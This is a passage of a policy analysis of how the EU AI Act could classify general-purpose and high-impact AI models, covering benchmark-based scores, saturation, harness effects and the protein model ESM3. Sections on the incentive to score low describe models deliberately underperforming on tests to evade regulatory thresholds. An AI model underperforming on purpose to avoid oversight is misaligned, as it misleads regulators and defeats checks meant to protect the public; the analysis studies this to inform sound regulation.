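| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
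| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the 15 models, eight pass with a cut-off of 3.5, four with 4.0 and only o1 with 4.5. Burden and colleagues consider 4.0 a reasonable intermediate value, partly because it admits the models that people intuitively regard as general. They name GPT-4o as an example, but their table gives it a score of 3.90. A cut-off of 4.0 would therefore exclude GPT-4o, which OpenAI sold as an all-purpose model for text, images and sound, while admitting a 14-billion-parameter distilled model.

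At a cut-off of 4.0, Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest openly available models of 2024, would not count as general-purpose. Its provider would then have no duties in either tier, even though the model's training compute creates a presumption that it belongs in the upper tier, which contains only general-purpose models.

These results suggest that the test measures the level of a model's abilities more than their breadth. The distilled models learned from R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason through problems at length, and that skill probably helps to some degree in all four domains. GPT-3.5 Turbo can translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about almost any subject, but only at a modest level, and it fails every cut-off in the table. The Act requires both range and competence, so a test has to take some account of level. But a high cut-off comes close to defining a leading model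 rather than a general-purpose one.

Recital 98 implies a much lower cut-off. Llama 3.2 1B, which is in the billion-parameter class that the recital treats as general, scores 1.61. A cut-off of 1.5 would include it and 12 other models and exclude only two older OpenAI models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002. This would suit the purpose of the lower tier better than 4.0, because companies that build on a model need information about it even if it reasons poorly.

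The scores also cast some doubt on the one-third rule. The distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 2.85, ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model at 2.63. Burden and colleagues did not test the original Qwen models, so their table does not show how much of this score comes from distillation. But if distillation did make a large difference, a small amount of compute changed the model's capabilities significantly, which is the kind of change the one-third rule is supposed to detect. A separate study in the JRC's collection proposes recognising modified models by changes in their behaviour.

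The method of averaging matters less, at least for these models. An ordinary average lets strong domains make up for a weak one, while a geometric or harmonic mean penalises the weak one more. Suppose a model scores 6 in three domains and 1 in the fourth. Its ordinary average is 4.75, its geometric mean about 3.8 and its harmonic mean about 2.7, so it would pass a threshold of 4.0 only on the ordinary average. The 15 real models have fairly even abilities, and their ordinary and harmonic means never differ by more than 0.14. The method would matter more for very uneven models, including specialised ones, whose status is most often in doubt.

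Burden and colleagues also consider requiring a model to pass in a minimum number of domains, perhaps three out of four. This avoids deciding how far one ability can compensate for another, but they find that small changes in the required number affect whether several models count as general-purpose. The result also depends on how evaluators divide the domains. In one experiment, Burden and colleagues split language into understanding and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative, which makes six abilities and doubles the influence of language and reasoning.

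A provider could also try to escape the Act by making its model underperform. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test environments and restricted access to the questions. These would help, but a model just above the cut-off would need to underperform only slightly to fall below it.

The test would probably work better for deciding exceptions than for replacing the Commission's criterion. Like other benchmarks, it works only on a finished model. But the provider of a programming model above 10^23 FLOP, or of a capable small model below it, currently has no agreed evidence to offer. Even without a fixed pass mark, a profile across several domains would give the provider and the Commission specific evidence to discuss.

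### Competent compared with whom?

Burden and colleagues propose tying the scale to human performance, because a score of 4.0 has no obvious meaning to a judge or a company director. On their proposed scale, one person in ten can solve a question at level 1, one in a thousand at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 5.

They have not yet done this calibration, so the published scores can't be read in this way. If they could, a cut-off of 4.0 would mean that a model had an even chance on questions that only one person in 10,000 could solve, which is far more than "competently" ordinarily means. The study also mentions a score of 50 per cent as an example of a human-based cut-off. If that means a task that half of people can do, it corresponds to level 0.3, which even Babbage-002, the weakest model tested, would exceed with its score of 0.57.

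Evaluators can calibrate the easier levels with a few dozen answers per question, but at level 5 they would have to test about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including fitting a curve to the results for moderately difficult questions and extending it upwards, or giving only the hardest questions to experts. Extending the curve assumes that difficulty keeps increasing in the same way beyond the measured range. Testing experts can show that someone can solve a question, but not how rare that ability is in the population.

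Evaluators also have to choose which population to compare the model with. A physics question at level 4 for the general public might be at level 1 for physicists, so the same model could look outstanding or mediocre depending on the comparison. Burden and colleagues suggest matching people's education to the domain, with a broad sample for language and a more educated one for scientific reasoning. But a score of 4 would then mean different things in different domains, which makes an average across them hard to interpret.

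Comparing a model with the human average would not solve the problem, because it ignores how widely people differ. Two tests could have the same human average of 50 per cent, with everyone scoring exactly 50 on the first and scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 on the second. A model that scored 37.5 on both would reach three-quarters of the human average each time, but it would do worse than everyone on the first test and better than more than a third of people on the second.

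The Act requires competence but does not specify what a model should be compared with. The Commission's criterion avoids this question because it does not measure competence, but the question still arises whenever a provider relies on one of the exceptions.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Article 3(63) defines a kind of model, but evaluators cannot test a model without at least some software to send it questions and collect the answers. Burden and colleagues call a language model without a usable interface an "inert matrix", because nobody can give it instructions. Any test of competence therefore includes some parts of a system, and someone has to decide which ones.

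Some tools greatly extend what a model can do without changing its parameters. Web search gives a model access to facts it never learned, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic. Developers also use scaffolding, software that guides a model through a task step by step, for instance by having it produce several solutions and check them.

The Act's wording gives some support for including tools in a test of generality. A general-purpose model must be suitable for integration into a variety of downstream systems, and Burden and colleagues argue that evaluators can judge its generality in the context of those systems. The Commission already treats tools as relevant in the upper tier, where it advises a provider contesting its model's status to describe the model's expected use of tools along with its design and training.

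The duties fall on the maker of the model, but another company often adds the tools. If the test included everything that customers might attach, a provider's legal status could depend on software that it did not write or foresee. A very good tool could also account for most of the score. Testing the model without tools avoids both problems, but it would underestimate models trained specifically to use them.

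Burden and colleagues recommend fixing a set of tools in advance and giving it to every model. This makes the results comparable, though it may disadvantage a model trained to work with its developer's own tools, and the authorities would have to update the set as new tools become common. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of tools to policymakers, and that choice could easily decide a case near the cut-off. GPT-4o's mean score is 0.10 below the cut-off of 4.0, so if the four domains count equally, a calculator that raised its reasoning score by 0.4 would be enough to make it a general-purpose model.

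## A proposed benchmark score for high-impact capabilities

Article 51 of the AI Act calls for benchmarks to show whether a model matches the most advanced models, but it doesn't specify which benchmarks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest which benchmarks to use and how to combine them into a single score. Like the generality test by Burden and colleagues, their proposal is an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) and does not bind the Commission. Hobbhahn and colleagues claim that their method can identify high-impact capabilities as Article 3(64) defines them, but leave open whether it is suitable for classification under Article 51.

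### From a table of results to one number

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the method relies on this. Suppose a tailor measures the height, arm length and shoe size of a hundred people. The three measurements mostly rise and fall together, so one number for "size", a weighted sum of all three, captures most of the differences between people. Principal component analysis is a standard calculation for finding such a sum. It chooses the weights that spread the cases as widely as possible, and statisticians call the result the first principal component. Applied to benchmark results, the calculation has four steps:

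1. Evaluators run many models, from weak to strong, on the same benchmarks and enter the results in a table.
2. For each benchmark they subtract the average result and divide by the spread, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate.
3. They calculate the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight.
4. They multiply a model's adjusted results by these weights and add them up.

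Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the sum as a measure of general capability. They took the idea from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found in 2024 that three components explained 97 per cent of the variation in results across a set of models.

The proposed basket contains six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of exam-style questions with ten possible answers each, and GPQA-diamond of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 contains the hardest of five grades of mathematics problems, and HumanEval short programming tasks. The other two test whether a model can work through a longer job with tools: SWE-bench Verified asks it to repair faults in real software, and MLE-Bench to do machine-learning engineering. Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated the method on the first four, using 33 models, and obtained this formula:

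Score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Results are expressed as fractions, so 80 per cent is 0.80. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier mainly because the models' results on it were closest together, so each point counts for more. After adjusting for spread, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23 and 26 per cent each. The constant at the end sets the average score of the 33 models to zero.

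A model with 80 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 60 on GPQA-diamond, 80 on MATH-level-5 and 92 on HumanEval would score:

2.08 + 1.96 + 1.84 + 1.82 − 5.25 = 2.45

A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 4.90, the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues use an illustrative threshold of 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the model in the example would have high-impact capabilities.

### Which models the score would catch

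The table shows seven of the 33 models, with benchmark results in per cent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
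| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models reach GPT-4o's score. One of them is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If Alibaba trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its training took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B scores lower than GPT-4o, although its training compute was almost four times the threshold. The benchmark score and the compute presumption therefore classify these two models in opposite ways, and the score fits the Act's definition better because it compares what the models can do.

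DeepSeek-R1's rank of 31st is plainly wrong. R1 is a more capable successor to DeepSeek-V3, but it kept using up its token allowance before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and call the table a proof of concept. They also estimated a few missing results, and the table oddly lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o. The weights come from this table, so a regulator would have to rebuild it carefully before using the formula.

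The choice of GPT-4o matters more than the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues call it arbitrary and say that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Had they used o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored 2.79, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. They leave the choice to the enforcement authority, which is to pick a model it considers borderline and so decide how far down the ranking "the most advanced" extends.

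Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that averages the four results. GPT-4o then scores about 64 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B about 59, and all seven models in the table rank in the same order as before. A company director or a judge can understand an average without learning statistics, so the simpler version seems the better choice for a legal test. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend it to an authority that wants the simplest reasonable approach.

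### Testing in stages

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money on models that obviously don't qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose three stages, with illustrative pass marks:

1. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro is out.
2. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with pass marks of 40 and 45 per cent.
3. Those that remain take the other benchmarks, and the evaluators calculate the overall score.

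The first stage would have removed 19 of the 33 models at almost no extra cost, since most developers run MMLU-Pro anyway. For the second stage, it is unclear whether a model drops out when it misses either pass mark or only when it misses both. Llama 3.1 405B missed the first mark by about four points and passed the second by 0.2. It would still have failed on its overall score, but a provider in that position would want to know whether it had to pay for the last stage.

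SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench account for most of the expense. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest using a subset of each, for example 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. As a rule of thumb, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. They also want benchmarks to be widely accepted, general, unsaturated and public.

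### How stable the ranking is

In the annexes, Hobbhahn and colleagues test whether small changes would alter the ranking. They compare the rankings before and after each change using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Leaving out any one of the four benchmarks gives values between 0.91 and 0.93, which means that about 4 per cent of pairs of models swap order. With only two benchmarks left, the values fall to between 0.80 and 0.88. Recalculating the weights from just three randomly chosen models still gives 0.81 on average. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes.

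That conclusion is fair for the ranking as a whole, but most pairs of models in it, such as o3-mini and Llama 2, are easy to order, and a legal threshold depends on the few models near it. In their mildest test, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result. Under the formula, errors of that size typically move a model's score by about 0.13, while Mistral Large scores only 0.05 below GPT-4o. Such errors would barely change the ranking, but they could move a company's model from just below the threshold to above it. Having the authority individually examine models within a margin around the threshold would address this better than making the weights more precise.

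The tests also can't establish that the four benchmarks measure the right thing. Principal component analysis finds what the chosen benchmarks have in common, and these four consist largely of questions about science, mathematics and code. A set with more planning or persuasion tasks might produce a different "general capability". The first component explains 69 per cent of the variation in this data, so the score leaves out nearly a third of the differences between models. Hobbhahn and colleagues list the dependence on the choice of models and benchmarks as a limitation of the method, and recommend that any policy using it allow better techniques to replace it.

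### Updates every six months

They expected their basket of benchmarks to become outdated quickly, so the authority would review the benchmarks, the threshold and the instructions for running the tests every six months, perhaps with the help of a multidisciplinary expert group. It would remove saturated benchmarks and could replace them with new ones that met the criteria. The threshold would normally rise, moving some models out of the upper tier.

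Under the proposed rule, a benchmark is saturated when the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of its ceiling, normally 100 per cent. The authority may lower the ceiling if, for example, some of the official answers are wrong.

Changing the basket also changes the formula, because the weights, the constant and the threshold all depend on which benchmarks the basket contains. A score of 2.45 in one edition would not be comparable with 2.45 in the next. The authority would therefore have to retest the reference model each time, along with enough other models to recalculate the weights. This is feasible, but it requires permanent staff and continued access to older models.

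### What became of the basket

By late 2026, most of the benchmarks in the JRC basket had gone out of use. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, classes MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and MATH-500 (a sample of the MATH problems) as legacy evaluations and omits HumanEval. According to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 covered nine benchmarks. None of them is in the JRC basket.

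GPQA-diamond illustrates how the saturation rule works. Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote that it was clearly not saturated in February 2025, when the best model in their table scored 71.7 per cent. On 1 September 2026, the top three scores on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, an independent testing company, were 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 per cent. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models. Under the JRC rule, however, it is not saturated, because none of the three models has reached 99 per cent.

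The authority could lower the ceiling, but it would have to set the ceiling at 95.7 per cent or less to bring all three models within a point of it. To do that, it would have to find that more than 4 per cent of the questions are faulty.

Vals AI's judgement is more useful here than the rule. The top five models in its results are within 1.5 points of each other, or three questions out of 198, and they include two of Google's cheaper Flash models. In the JRC formula that gap amounts to about 0.05, well below the effect of ordinary measurement error. The rule also failed on the study's own data. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval had plausibly stopped separating leading models by May 2025, but the rule would have kept it in the basket because the best three results in their table are 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 per cent. A better rule would be based on whether the leading models' scores differ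 by more than the scores from repeated runs of the same model.

Saturation affects the total as well. A model with 95 per cent on all four tests scores 4.39 and one with 97 per cent scores 4.60, a difference of 0.21, which is a tenth of the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini. Recalculating the weights from strong models alone would not help, because the method divides by the spread of results. If that spread is small and mostly due to chance, the new formula would magnify chance differences.

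### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also fail long before models reach its ceiling. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI abandoned a test it had helped create in 2024. The best published result at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the JRC rule would not have flagged a problem.

OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). Some of the automatic checks require a detail that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name, and so reject correct repairs. Others test for features that the description leaves out. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. Still, those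 82 tasks make up about 16 per cent of the full 500. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent.

Models can also pass some of these tasks because they have already seen the answers. The tasks come from public software projects that model developers also use as training material. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, each model reproduced either the original repair or details of the task description word for word. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model has seen during training. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

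This kind of contamination is hard to reconcile with the JRC proposal's requirement that benchmarks be public. Providers need the questions to test their own models, but public questions can end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues mention a compromise in which the authority keeps some questions secret and lets providers submit models for testing through an online interface. This would be harder to run, but given OpenAI's findings it looks like the safer basis for a legal test.

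Other organisations have shown that a combined score can remain useful when individual tests no longer are. Epoch AI calculates its capabilities index from 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models, so no single benchmark has much influence. Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index as they become less useful. On version 5 of that index, three leading models scored 59, 58 and 57 in late 2026, while the cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). An up-to-date set of tests can therefore separate the leaders from models well behind them, which is most of what Article 3(64) requires.

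### One model, two scores

Newer benchmarks often test whether a model can act over many steps, and their results depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, for example, consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, which a player has to work out by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, with both results appearing on the same day.

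The set-ups differ in what the model retains between moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves, for every company. In it, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with these features and its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at the maximum setting.

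OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026 with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from a set-up that favours its products, but it also uses these settings in ChatGPT, so the higher figure is probably closer to what customers get.

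A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with a test procedure, and comparing scores from different procedures can be badly misleading. Astra's 99.9 per cent, from a different harness, circulated widely beside Sol's 7.8 per cent from the standard one. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which was still far above Sol's score but also far from perfect.

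If the law set the threshold for high-impact capabilities at 80 per cent on such a test, Astra would fall above or below it depending on the harness, and Article 3(64) does not settle which result counts. ARC Prize prefers the common harness for comparing companies' models and now publishes both results. The provider's own features also matter for a law concerned with what people can do with a model, since customers will use them. The authority could run every model in both set-ups and count the better result. This would treat companies alike and still count abilities that don't show up in the common harness.

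Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised part of the problem and prescribe, for the question-and-answer tests, how to ask the questions, how much randomness to allow in the answers and how many runs to average. For longer tasks, they would give every model the same few basic tools, arguing that the authority needs to know only how models compare, not how well each can perform at its best. This argument holds if a better set-up would help all models about equally. DeepSeek-R1's position in their table gives reason to doubt that, since one unsuitable token limit moved it from among the leaders to near the bottom.

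Such tests are also expensive. Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, far above the $1,000 limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. The cheap tests in their basket are mostly saturated, so a more durable basket would probably have to include some expensive ones.

### The incentive to score low

Companies normally want high benchmark scores. The European Commission (2025), summarising research on benchmarking, describes a competitive culture in which scores may matter more than the understanding tests were supposed to provide. Under the JRC proposal, a high score would also bring legal duties, so a company near the threshold would have a reason to score lower.

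A model might not have to do much worse to evade the benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B could have fallen below GPT-4o's score by losing about four points on GPQA-diamond alone. The staged procedure makes evasion easier, because a model that fails MMLU-Pro never takes the other tests. Even o3-mini, the top model in the table, would have avoided further examination by scoring 15 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem that a metric captures only part of what a law is meant to achieve. Once legal consequences depend on the metric, developers have more reason to satisfy it at the expense of the law's purpose. The paper mainly concerns companies that improve one measured property, such as fairness, while neglecting others. A capability threshold instead gives companies a reason to lower the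 measured result while keeping the underlying ability.

Hobbhahn and colleagues write that a provider could do this by training its model to do badly on the tests or by testing the model badly. To prevent the first, they propose a ban on training with the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, which statistical analysis or whistleblowers could help to enforce. They rely on detailed testing instructions to prevent the second. If the authority gets a substantially better result with the method the provider claims to have used, the authority's result prevails.

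They also expect reputation to discourage both, since a low score makes a model look weak to customers. This works only while customers see the score. A provider could hardly tell the Commission that its model failed GPQA-diamond while advertising 95 per cent, but if companies no longer publish results on an old benchmark, a low score won't hurt their reputation. The deterrent weakens as a benchmark ages, which is another reason to replace tests promptly. Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA results for models released between 2023 and 2025 mostly agreed with its independent runs. This suggests that developers generally report honestly, but these developers had an incentive to overstate their scores, not to understate them.

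Bad testing is the harder of the two to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent without any manipulation because it was tested with a generic harness that had two settings switched off. If the instructions allowed such a harness, a provider could use it openly and report the result truthfully. The authority would get the same low figure by repeating the method, so the proposed remedy would not apply. To catch this, the authority would need the power to choose a better method and enough expertise to know that one existed.

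### General ability and particular dangers

The score is meant to identify models whose capabilities may pose systemic risk, but none of its benchmarks directly tests for a danger. Vanschoren, one of the proposal's three authors, examined this gap in a companion JRC study on safety benchmarks. He accepts that general capability is strongly related to the potential for harmful behaviour, but argues that a very capable model need not be very risky, and that a model less capable than the leading ones may still help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

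The formula gives some reason to share his doubt. Two models can reach the same score with different strengths, and the tests contain few questions about the practical steps in making a pathogen. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn that programming benchmarks would be a poor measure of biological capabilities. So although a high score is a good reason to look for dangers, a score below the threshold is weak evidence that there are none.

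Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" that would classify models by a combination of general capability and tested tendencies to cause harm. Tests for cybersecurity harms are fairly mature, and cover matters such as whether a model will help with an attack or follow hidden instructions. Tests for manipulation are at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money, which may not reveal much about its effect on people. AI Luminate, from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, and many models tested on it give unsafe answers more than 10 per cent of the time.

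Many of these tests measure whether a model refuses a dangerous request, not whether it could fulfil one. This matters most for models like Llama 3.1 405B, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. A good safety result for the released version is therefore weak evidence that modified versions are safe. Testers would also have to examine a version without safeguards, as some researchers already do when testing for capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons.

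Vanschoren also proposes testing in stages, which conflicts with his own argument. All models would first take general capability tests and some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only those that exceeded the capability threshold, raised concerns in these checks or served a high-risk field such as medicine would go on to the tests for weapons and cyberattacks. A model with mediocre general capabilities but unusual knowledge of pathogens could therefore finish testing without anyone checking that knowledge. A short biology test in the first stage would reduce that risk with little extra work.

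The dual trigger also fits poorly with the Act. A model with high-impact capabilities would belong in the upper tier even if it passed every safety test, and a weaker model that failed them could enter only by designation. Safety benchmarks would be more useful to a provider contesting its model's status. Such a provider currently has little accepted evidence that its model poses no systemic risk, and results from independent safety tests, including tests with the safeguards removed, would be directly relevant.

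## ESM3: a specialised biology model below the compute threshold

ESM3 is EvolutionaryScale's model of proteins. It works with a protein's sequence (the order of its amino acids), three-dimensional structure and function. Users enter partial information, such as part of a sequence or keywords for a desired function, and the model fills in the rest, much as BERT fills gaps in sentences. In one demonstration, according to The Decoder, it designed a fluorescent protein only 58 per cent similar to the closest known one.

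The same ability could help scientists design vaccines and, some researchers fear, help someone make a biological weapon. But ESM3's developers, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), report in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* that training the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The European Commission does not expect providers of models below that threshold to notify it or take on the upper tier's duties unless it has designated their model.

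Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act's duties for such models should apply to ESM3. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 now, but that the Commission could change this without new legislation. The Commission would have to accept that a model confined to proteins is general enough to be a general-purpose model, and then designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) and Annex XIII despite its low compute.

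The formula for training compute implies that the largest of ESM3's three versions processed about 1.8 trillion tokens, or a little over two passes through the 771 billion unique tokens in its training data. The table's compute estimates for the two smaller versions are based on the assumption that they processed the same number.

| Version | Parameters | Access | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
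| Small | 1.4 billion | Open version free to download for research | About 1.5 × 10^22, estimated |
| Medium | 7 billion | Through an online interface | About 7.6 × 10^22, estimated |
| Large | 98 billion | Through an online interface | 1.07 × 10^24, published |

Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute the published training compute figure to the smallest version, which would have needed about 165 passes through the data to reach that figure. The mistake matters because they base their assessment on this small open version, which a malicious user could most easily copy. Training it probably took less than even the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's indicator for general-purpose models. If the three sizes come from separate training runs, as seems likely, the Commission would have to designate each separately.

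### Is a protein model general-purpose?

Only general-purpose models can enter the upper tier by either route, so ESM3 must first meet the definition in Article 3(63). It clearly meets the condition about integration, since laboratories can pass its designs to other software for screening. It is unclear whether it has "significant generality" and can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Qureshi and colleagues list several tasks, including generating new sequences, predicting a structure, finding a sequence to fit a given structure and describing a protein's function.

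The best argument from the text for treating ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model is recital 98, which sets a threshold of a billion parameters. Even the smallest ESM3 model exceeds it, and the ESM3 data set has over 200 times as many tokens as BERT's. Taken literally, though, the recital would also cover a billion-parameter weather model trained in the same way, and the Commission regards weather models as outside the definition.

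Qureshi and colleagues also infer that the legislators were thinking beyond human language, because recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development and Annex XIII names biological sequences. This is weak evidence, because a language model can also help with weapons and can process biological sequences alongside text. The annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose, so it can't show that a model limited to biology is general-purpose.

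The Commission's guidelines are a bigger obstacle, because ESM3 doesn't meet their condition on output. Hayes and colleagues call ESM3 a language model, but the Commission's reasons for choosing language suggest that it means human language. The guidelines' examples of narrow models also include one trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems, and a protein is arguably a physical system.

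That example isn't decisive, because a weather model answers one kind of question, while ESM3 answers several. ESM3 answers them all by filling in missing information, but a chatbot also does everything by predicting the next token. In another reading, which concedes too much, Qureshi and colleagues reason that if the Commission excludes a model that can only sing lyrics, it must exclude one with no human language at all. But the Commission excludes the singing model because it does so few things, and whether ESM3 does few things is what is in dispute.

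The strongest argument against ESM3's generality is that almost any specialised field contains several tasks. A chess model might play, comment on games, rate players and compose puzzles, but few people would call it general-purpose. If variety within one field were enough, the definition would exclude only models that perform a single task, and "significant" generality would mean very little. A provider could also invoke the Act's exemption for scientific research, since much of ESM3's use is research, but its commercial availability makes this argument less certain.

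Under the current texts, the provider has the better argument. The Commission could disagree, since its guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, but the provider would certainly quote those guidelines in court. Qureshi and colleagues therefore prefer to combine a designation with revised guidelines. The Commission could drop the language condition, or add a test for models that perform a wide range of tasks within one specialised domain. It can do either without the Parliament or the Council, though a court could still disagree.

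### Equivalent to which models?

If ESM3 were a general-purpose model, the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk despite its low compute. To do so, the Commission would have to take the Annex XIII criteria into account and find that ESM3 has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities in Article 51(1)(a).

Designating ESM3 would mean comparing it with the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 can't write a paragraph or a computer program, so across all tasks it is far less capable than GPT-6 Astra. In protein design, however, it was a leading model when it appeared. Annex XIII gives some support for comparing models field by field, because it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each type of input and output. This kind of comparison is the most promising part of the case for designation, but nobody has set such a threshold for biological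 sequences. The Commission would also need current evidence, since a leading model from 2024 may no longer match the best ones.

Qureshi and colleagues base their argument mainly on danger instead. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements can compound because an attacker has to complete every step. If each of the seven steps had a 50 per cent chance of success, the attack would succeed about once in 128 tries. Raising the chance to 60 per cent in four steps would increase that to about once in 62.

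These numbers only illustrate the reasoning, because Qureshi and colleagues made subjective judgements from ESM3's documentation and did not measure its effect. They acknowledge that their model simplifies practical barriers such as obtaining materials and using a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much to real-world risk, but other researchers expect them to help attackers significantly.

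Even good evidence that a model is dangerous would be hard to use under the Act, because high-impact capabilities depend on how the model ranks against others, not on how much harm it could do. The Commission could try to rely on an equivalent "impact", but recital 111 connects impact with reach, meaning how widely people use a model. That wording would not easily cover a dangerous model with few users.

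Designation would also come late for ESM3. If EvolutionaryScale first supplied the model in the EU in 2024, the transition for older models would give the company until 2 August 2027 to comply. Restricting access is a typical safeguard, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, and the larger versions already have safety filters. The decision would matter more for later biology models.

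Qureshi and colleagues suggest two other remedies. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer, but it would remove the weakest part of the argument. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. That would restrict transfers across the EU's borders but not misuse within them. The US executive order of October 2023 addressed biological models more directly by setting a separate compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

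### How designation works

A designation starts with a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel unless the Commission acts on its own initiative. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) says the panel has up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. A simple majority can issue an alert, which must identify the provider and give the relevant facts and reasons. If the panel needs more information first, a third of its members can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain it from the provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

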